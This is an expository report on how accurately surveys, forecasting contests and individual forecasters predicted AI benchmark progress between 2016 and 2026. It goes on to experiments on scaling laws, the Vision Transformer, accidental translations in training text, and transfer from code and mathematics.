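Their mistakes were mostly overestimates for games and underestimates for language and code. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance, but four of these had not happened: beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Six other tasks happened although the researchers had thought them less likely than not. Five of these involve language or code, such as writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. All six together account for about 70 percent of the total penalty.

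Levermore calls his verdicts somewhat subjective and puts the true number of completed tasks between 7 and 15. For example, he counted transcription as done, although the task requires transcribing varied accents in a noisy room as well as a typical person can, and claims of human parity in speech recognition are still disputed. Reversing that verdict would improve the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.19.

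He counted StarCraft as not done. The program AlphaStar had beaten a professional in January 2019, but the survey's task required winning at least half the games against the very best players, using only a video of the screen.

### The same tasks in 2026

The researchers' median dates imply at least an even chance of success within ten years of the survey for 28 of the 32 tasks. Several of Levermore's negative verdicts are out of date. GPT-4 appeared a month after he made them, and it could write good essays even for college classes, according to *Language models surprised us*, a Planned Obsolescence essay by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes the state of AI in mathematics and games as of August 2026.

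| Task | Even chance by | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | Done in 2023 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person without training as a translator | 2023 | Probably done for most widely spoken languages, judging by the WMT contests |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | Open. A general model finished a Pokémon game, but needed about 50 hours |
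| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a related contest |
| Choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | AI has settled more than a dozen open questions. Whether it can write the papers is disputed |

The researchers were close to right about the pace of progress on essays and translation. Their largest error about the order of progress was in mathematics. They expected AI systems to fold laundry and win at Angry Birds about 30 years before matching the best Putnam students, and about 45 years before proving publishable theorems. By February 2023, AI systems had not achieved either the laundry or the Angry Birds task, and within another three and a half years they were proving new mathematical results.

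### The surveys of 2019 and 2022

By 2019 researchers expected AI to do some of the tasks sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 296 people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues think the early successes of transformers with language may explain the change. The forecast dates for assembling LEGO sets and composing hit songs also moved earlier.

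The forecast date for human-level AI barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, though a shift of that size in so small a group may be chance. These researchers had revised the order in which they expected AI to master individual tasks without concluding that the whole field was moving faster.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence reports that respondents still expected AI to need years before it could write a history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Both happened within months. The respondents underestimated how fast language models would improve, even though they had already seen these models exceed expectations several times.

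### Steinhardt's contest and Minerva

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had a $5,000 prize fund.

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, came partly from Steinhardt's own group. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and a system must give an exact answer to each. Computer science students given an hour for 20 of the problems got between 40 and 90 percent right. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects, and guessing gets 25 percent right on average. One of the other two benchmarks tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and the other tested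 whether it could classify small photographs altered to mislead it.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Actions in videos | – | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Altered photographs | – | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and both language results fell far into the upper tails. They had considered any MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely.

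The forecasters in the contest also got the order of the gains wrong. They expected scores to rise by 13 points on MMLU and only 6 on MATH, but scores rose by about 24 on MMLU and 43 on MATH. Resistance to altered photographs improved more slowly than they expected, so their mistake was not general pessimism about AI.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a system that Google published on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Google took a large general language model and trained it further on about 26 billion word fragments of mathematical text. Minerva attempted each problem many times, writing out its reasoning step by step before each answer, and submitted the most common answer. This vote helps even when most attempts fail. If 30 percent of the attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over a dozen wrong ones, the right answer usually gets the most votes.

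The MATH paper reported that scores rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods as well as larger models. This was partly right, since training on specialised text, writing out reasoning and voting among answers are all improvements in method. But each was simple and worked with existing models, so the improvement took about a year and a half.

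The size of this surprise depended on a single paper. Before Minerva, the best published score on MATH was about 7 percent, the same as in early 2021, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20 percent. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Over a longer period, the forecasters' underestimate of the pace of progress is harder to dismiss, because they had expected 52 percent by June 2025, three years after Minerva reached that level.

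Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold, writing in 2021 that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50 percent.

The miss doesn't seem to be due to poor effort by the forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which probably made the error on MMLU look worse. But Steinhardt also paid about 2,500 dollars to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast performance on MATH in 2026 without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50 percent by then, and it happened in 2022.

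### Better forecasts in 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to that score or a lower one. On MMLU, GPT-4's 86.4 percent fell at his 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well or slightly better.

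He had also listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and most of them contributed. He forgot that developers would also train the larger models on more data.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH in the second year, but their median forecast for MMLU was again far too low. It was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published systems would already give about 74 percent. One good year on two benchmarks is weak evidence of skill, but it does suggest that people who knew the research could forecast a benchmark a year ahead once they wrote down numbers and reasons, which few of them had done in 2021.

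### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists who have consistently beaten both experts and the public at predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks in those questions, tests whether a system understands long texts.

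| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In all four cases, progress was faster than forecast. The olympiad result, which general language models achieved without a formal proof checker, was the largest miss for both groups. The experts thought it almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their Brier penalty would be only slightly lower, at 0.84 compared with 0.95.

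The superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH from the start. In the tournament's first round, held around the time Minerva appeared, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. They raised their forecasts considerably in the second round.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million. A forecaster who corrected for a general tendency to underestimate technology would therefore have done worse on climate questions.

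Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

We can learn little about AI in particular from this result. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. On MATH, a line through the scores published before Minerva would have been flat, and extending it would not have predicted the jump.

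Participants' accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their views on catastrophic risks later in the century, so the results do not show whose long-term views deserve more trust.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. They could also add a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Epoch AI describes most participants as early in their careers and unusually confident that AI would advance quickly. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

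| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
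| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On the whole, the forecasters predicted the pace of progress well. The last column should be close to 80 percent if their ranges were well judged, and only Cybench falls clearly short. They were less accurate about how the benchmarks would rank. They expected AI to finish 26 points higher on software repair than on security tasks, but the two scores ended almost level.

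Epoch AI can only guess why the Cybench forecasts missed, because few participants explained their reasoning. Some had thought the benchmark was hard without checking its past trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts unwelcome attention. The second group misjudged what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

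The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 24 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. The median forecast made before this news was about 30 percent too low, and the median made after it was about 10 percent too high. These errors offset each other when the forecasts were combined, giving an overall median of 40 percent.

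Comparisons on the other tests have problems too. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed during the year, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

The forecasters did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars by the end of 2025, and it reached 30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of 4.7 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would grow two to three times, which would have produced no more than 19 billion even from the correct figure of about 6.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the forecast ranges contained the result. The forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's main problem, and 0.6 percent did.

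Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its own models. The median estimates were 60 percent for computer security, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are too few to tell skill from luck.

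### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. She reviewed her answers in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast had been far too low. She also made new predictions for the end of 2026. In each of five domains, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing and a harder one she gave about a 20 percent chance. She checked these predictions in August, delegating much of the work to two AI models.

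| Domain | Task at 80 percent | State in August | Task at 20 percent | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Possible by December |
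| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make an excellent text game with ten hours of play | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, that playing and designing games were a bit ahead, and that logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. The order of progress was also surprising. She had given AI the same low chance of writing a journal-quality mathematics paper as of planning a wedding. Seven months later, she considered the mathematics "beaten in spirit", but would not yet say that AI could organise a children's party.

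Several people who replied to Cotra on social media doubted that the systems could explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves, so whether the prediction has come true depends on how much of it is about writing. She also graded her own forecasts, using a good deal of judgement. She points out that her list is also biased towards tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI than the rest of human work. Most of the lists in this section share this bias.

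### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of these hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

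The test set had only 15 problems, so this apparent five-year error reflects an improvement of a handful of problems. A reader commented that the four leading models at the time had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, reaching the 2030 forecast almost at once.

A benchmark forecast that the panel made in spring 2026 also looks too low. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of software task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey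 was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase the panel had expected by December came within three weeks.

The superforecasters had become more optimistic than the experts on this question. They expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts.

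They still place general intelligence much further in the future. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Nobody can check these forecasts yet. A record of underestimating benchmark progress does not prove that the dates are too late, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure general ability.

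AI systems may soon compete with human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's own test. The Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Many of the test's questions concern share prices, armed conflicts and economic statistics, and the result does not show that AI systems can predict AI progress.

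### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many measurable predictions along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened and puts measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. With more data in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 were on schedule. Both men worked on the scenario, so an independent grader might be stricter, but the result they published counts against their own dates.

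Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups of forecasters over 18 months. He writes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of believing company hype.

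The results from 2021 to 2026 thus suggest that forecasters tended to underestimate the pace of progress, at least in language, code and mathematics. But their errors are less independent than they seem. MATH appears in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, some of the same people took part in several of these exercises, and one improvement in language models can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once.

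### Which fields surprised forecasters, and which methods they foresaw

In Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (2022), a user of the site reviewed its AI forecasts field by field. The user concluded that progress in programming and StarCraft had surprised the site's forecasters, progress in image generation had partly surprised them, and progress in protein folding, poker and a test of language understanding had not. Before AlphaStar's match, the forecasters had expected a win over a professional StarCraft player to take another 18 months.

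The fields without a surprise are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. The site asked its main question about protein folding only after DeepMind's system had nearly solved the problem. On poker, users had put the probability near the middle, so no outcome could have surprised them much. The essay also has no fixed definition of a surprise and warns against reading the tally as a rate. Forecasters also expected progress too soon on Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game that is hard for AI because it rewards only long, exact sequences of moves. By the site's criteria, the game was still unbeaten two and a half years after the date they had predicted.

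None of these surveys and contests included a question about which method would bring the progress or which field it would come from. Their results can show that progress came at a different pace or in a different order than forecasters expected, but not how well anyone predicts its source. Judging that requires looking at individual predictions.

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, predicted in October 2020 that networks based on attention, the transformer's central mechanism, would move from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. The prediction came true within about a year. By the end of 2021, Karpathy's thread on the consolidation of AI treated the use of one design for both text and images as an established fact.

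The prediction named a method, the field it would come from and the field it would spread to, which made it more specific than any forecast in the scored surveys. It was less bold than it may look today, because several groups had published experiments with transformers on images earlier in 2020. Benaich and Hogarth were generalists who read across fields, and they only had to notice that the transfer had begun.

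## Experiments: what carries progress from one task to another

In the case histories, the method, the data, the chips and the people all changed within a few years. Researchers have since run experiments that vary one of these and keep the rest fixed. They have tested three possible causes of surprising progress: a method that responds to more data in the same way in every field, a method that beats other methods only above a certain amount of data, and training data that contains examples of a task without the developers' knowledge. Newer experiments test whether training a model in mathematics or programming also improves it at other tasks.

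### The same learning curve in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how neural networks improve with more data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Their experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

For each field they chose leading network designs and a large training set. They trained on small portions of the set, starting at around a thousandth of it, and roughly doubled the portion each time. At each step they searched for the network size that worked best and tested the result on the same held-back examples. In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

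ε(m) = α × m^β

Here ε is the error, m is the number of training examples, and α depends on the task and the network. The exponent β is negative and determines how steeply the error falls. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^β, whether the starting point is a thousand examples or a million.

Suppose a speech recogniser and a translation system each get 20 percent of their output wrong. Ten times as much data would lower the speech error to about 10 percent, because β was −0.299 and 10^−0.299 is about 0.50. The translation error would fall only to about 15 percent, because β was −0.128 and 10^−0.128 is about 0.74.

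| Task | What counts as error | β | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong word fragments | −0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Language modelling | Penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability | −0.066 | 86% | 36,000 times |

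The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. The translation experiments used up to 4.5 million sentence pairs, so halving the error from there would take about a billion pairs if the curve continued that far.

Improving the network's design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. For example, two quite different speech recognisers had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

The power law holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, mislabelled and inherently ambiguous examples must eventually stop the error from falling, although Hestness and colleagues reached that floor only in toy problems. Their largest networks also tended to do slightly worse than the curve predicted, because they were hard to train.

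Exponents from different fields are not strictly comparable, because each field measures error differently. Even within image classification, ten times the data halved the top-1 error but cut the top-5 error by two thirds. Theory did not help predict the exponents either, since most earlier work had derived values of −0.5 or −1. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) states that studies of this kind show a power law exists but do not provide a way to predict a particular model's error.

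These fields responded similarly to more data, which helps to explain why one method took over speech recognition, image recognition and translation in turn. It also explains why Deng and colleagues were broadly right in 2013 to expect the lessons from speech to apply elsewhere. The exponents fit the order of events, since the curves were steeper in speech and vision, where neural networks beat older methods in 2011 and 2012, than in translation, where they did so in 2016. But the evidence covers only four fields, and the measurements came after these events.

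The experiments cannot show why neural networks beat the older methods, because Hestness and colleagues did not test Gaussian mixtures or phrase tables. They are also little help in predicting capabilities that researchers were not targeting. A forecaster can use the language-modelling curve to estimate how well a model will predict the next word, but not when it will be able to write a program.

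### A method that wins only with enough data

Hestness and colleagues concluded from the equal slopes that researchers should be able to compare designs on fairly small training sets, because the better design should stay ahead as the data grows. Three years later, a system called the Vision Transformer showed that a design that leads on small training sets can fall behind on larger ones.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, which other Google researchers had designed for translation, to photographs with as few changes as possible. The program cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The transformer then processes the patches as if they were the words of a sentence.

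A convolutional network has useful assumptions about pictures built into its connections. It combines neighbouring pixels first, and it looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. The Vision Transformer has very few such assumptions built in, and it has to learn from examples which patches of a picture lie next to each other.

In the first experiment, the team trained the system on three collections of labelled pictures and then adapted it to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table shows how often its first guess was correct.

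| Pictures in the first training stage | Smaller version (86 million weights) | Larger version (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k, public) | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million (JFT, owned by Google) | 84.15% | 87.12% |

With the smallest collection, convolutional networks were more accurate. With the larger collections, the Vision Transformer overtook them.

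The second experiment was a stricter comparison. The team trained several networks on random selections of 9, 30 and 90 million pictures from Google's collection, and on the whole collection, with the same settings each time. One version of the Vision Transformer ran slightly faster than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

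Two power laws with different exponents must cross somewhere. Suppose that with a million pictures, a specialist's method has an error of 20 percent and an exponent of −0.20, while a newcomer's has an error of 30 percent and an exponent of −0.35. If the data grows by a factor r, the newcomer catches up when r^0.15 = 30/20, or at about 15 million pictures. With 100 million pictures, the errors are 8 percent for the specialist and 6 percent for the newcomer. Someone who compares the methods only at a million pictures would reject the newcomer's, but also testing them at 100,000 would show that the gap had shrunk from 35 points to 10 as the data grew.

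The crossing does not strictly contradict Hestness and colleagues, who had compared less varied designs. Their speech recognisers all used recurrent networks, and their image classifiers were all ResNets. They also enlarged the network as the data grew, whereas each network in the Google test stayed the same size. So ResNet-50 may have levelled off partly because it was too small for the data.

A vision specialist in 2020 would normally have tested a new design on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. The Vision Transformer would have scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, and enlarging it would have made it worse. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this result "seemingly discouraging". It also made theoretical sense, because the design lacked the assumptions that had made convolutional networks successful. Even with 9 million pictures, seven times the usual number, the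 Vision Transformer would still have scored lower.

Most specialists could not have run the decisive test, because Google did not share its 303 million pictures, but they could have run a smaller one. The larger version of the model did well after training on the 14 million public pictures. That training took about 30 days on a cloud machine with eight processor cores, which anyone could rent.

At large scale, the Vision Transformer's advantage was mostly that it needed less computation. The best version reached 88.55 percent on ImageNet, hardly more than the previous record of about 88.5 percent, but it took about a fifth of the processor time. In a controlled comparison on the full Google collection, the Vision Transformer needed a quarter to a half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

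The transformer came from translation, but vision specialists helped bring it to their field. Five of the seven researchers behind BiT, a leading convolutional system, also worked on the Vision Transformer, as did one of the transformer's inventors. These specialists had access to far more images and computing power than most other vision researchers.

The amount of data at which the ranking changes also depends on the settings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that strong measures against overfitting were essential when they trained on ImageNet alone, so better measures might make the ranking change at a smaller dataset size. This had already happened in translation, where Sennrich and Zhang used better settings and found that the ranking changed with much less text than Koehn and Knowles had measured.

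A crossing therefore explains translation better than the other historical cases, because researchers measured one there. AlexNet probably fits too, although nobody at the time compared it with the older methods on training sets of increasing size. Speech recognition fits less well. Microsoft's deep network cut sentence errors by 16 percent with only 24 hours of training speech, so something besides a shortage of data had also held neural networks back.

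### Translations hidden in the training text

GPT-2 could translate a little French because its English training text happened to contain some. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) measured how much of this accidental material PaLM had seen and what difference it made. PaLM, a larger language model from Google, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion word fragments, half of them from social media conversations.

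The three researchers used software to label the language of each word fragment and found that about 1.4 percent of all passages combined English with one of 44 other languages. They then read 100 English–French passages. In 20 of them, one part was a translation of another. In another 20, the English and French parts were more loosely related, for example as a text and its summary. Most of the others mixed unrelated material, cited French names and titles, or showed people switching between languages.

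Another program matched sentences with the same meaning and found more than 30 million translated pairs in PaLM's text. These pairs were good enough to train an ordinary translation system. One trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from the WMT contest's data.

To see whether these pairs mattered, the researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on text mixed in the same proportions as PaLM's. They then retrained the models from scratch, replacing the passages that contained translations, which made up only 0.5 percent of the training text, with other bilingual text. In further runs they removed all bilingual passages, and finally all non-English text. The table shows the average BLEU scores for translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples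 in the input.

| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as PaLM's | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translations, the smaller model lost more than half of its score, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. The larger model may have made better use of weak clues, such as words that look alike in related languages. The filters also missed some foreign text, so the "English only" text was not entirely English. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on this text could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

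Briakou and colleagues did not retrain PaLM, which has almost 70 times as many weights as their larger model. If the trend continued, accidental translations would make little difference to PaLM's scores in the major languages. They may still matter for smaller languages, but both test models translated those so poorly that the experiment provides little evidence.

A later paper, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), found a larger effect. Removing all bilingual documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations, between 10 and 17 percent of the bilingual material, raised it to 20.2. Restoring text that switches between languages, which made up 72 percent, raised it only to 12.4. Some of the loss came from the model answering in the wrong language. Without bilingual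 documents, it wrote German less than half the time when asked to translate into German.

The timing of the translations in training can also matter. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) put translated text at the start of training, and the model completely lost its ability to translate once that text ran out.

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that models can also learn to translate from text that isn't translated. Further training an existing model on text in one language alone recovered most of the gain that translated text had produced in translating Xhosa, a South African language. Disabling the parts of the model most involved in translation also made it worse at other language tasks. These findings may be consistent with the other results if a model needs some translations to learn what translating is, but can then apply the skill to a new language after training on enough text in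 it. The experiment did not test that explanation directly, because the model could already translate before the extra training began.

Hidden data probably accounts for much of GPT-2's skill in French, since GPT-2 was close in size to the smaller of the two models that Briakou and colleagues retrained. It is also consistent with GPT-3's ability to program, which Chen and colleagues traced to code on web pages, and with Qwen-Edit's ability to estimate distances. It cannot explain the advances in speech and image recognition between 2009 and 2012, because developers deliberately trained those systems on labelled examples of the task.

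This cause was partly predictable. Across the 44 languages, the amount of ordinary text in a language correlated at 0.94 with the number of passages containing translations. A forecaster who knew only how much text PaLM's training data contained in each language could therefore have estimated which languages it also contained translations for.

But a test may not reveal an ability even when the model was trained on the right data. PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points, on a character-based score from 0 to 100, when the researchers labelled the expected answer "Français:" instead of "French:", using a kind of label they had found in the training text. Most of the improvement came from PaLM answering in the right language more often, so earlier tests had underestimated its ability to translate.

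Developers now also add translations to training data on purpose. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on documents placed next to their translations and then on ordinary text. They became better at both translation and general language tasks than models given the same amount of training on ordinary text alone. Accidental translations are still hard to avoid. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a nine-language training set that contained a few translations even though its makers had not deliberately included any.

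### Whether code teaches a model to reason

Developers often include program code in the training text of general-purpose models, partly because they expect it to improve reasoning. Several experiments support this expectation. For example, Aryabumi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model did best overall when about a quarter of its training text was code.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, came to a different conclusion using a training set of about 10 trillion word fragments. They sorted the text into seven kinds and trained models with and without pure code (programs stripped of comments and explanations). When they left out the code, they used more of the other kinds of text to keep the total amount of training the same.

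As expected, the model trained with code was much better at programming, but its scores on mathematics benchmarks were 14 percent lower on average. Training with code made almost no difference on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but scores were 23 percent lower on MATH and 47 percent lower on OlympiadBench, which has harder contest problems.

Removing mathematics instead of code gave mixed results. The model trained on mathematics scored 37 percent higher than the model trained without it on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, but 17 percent lower on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about what short programs do.

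Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement with earlier studies partly to different definitions of code. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web-page markup as code, though it contains a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues put text that mixes code with explanations in a separate category and kept it in the training data for both models. Their result is therefore evidence against the idea that pure code helps with mathematics, but it does not test whether worked explanations containing code help.

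They also replaced part of the mathematical text with highly structured worked solutions, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Scores on OlympiadBench rose by 48 percent, while those on GSM8K fell by 6 percent. They had found these solutions with a program trained to distinguish code from other text, so the most useful mathematics was laid out rather like code.

The fixed training budget makes pure code look more harmful than it may be. The model without code was trained on more mathematics instead, which by itself should make it better at mathematics. A developer who added code without removing other data might see no loss. Relative changes also look large on hard benchmarks because small models solve few of the problems to begin with.

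The effect of code also differs between tasks that seem similar. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), when the share of code rose from 25 to 45 percent, scores improved on some science and social questions but fell on physical reasoning. The study warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

Transfer can also make learning faster without improving the final result, as it did when Codex started from GPT-3's weights. *Nothing from Something* (2026) likewise found that small models similar to GPT-2 learned the concept of zero faster if they had first trained on ordinary language.

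### What carries over from mathematics

After general training on text, developers train a model further on particular skills. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce solutions from another source, often a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem itself, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using the same mathematics problems and the same starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training.

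| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

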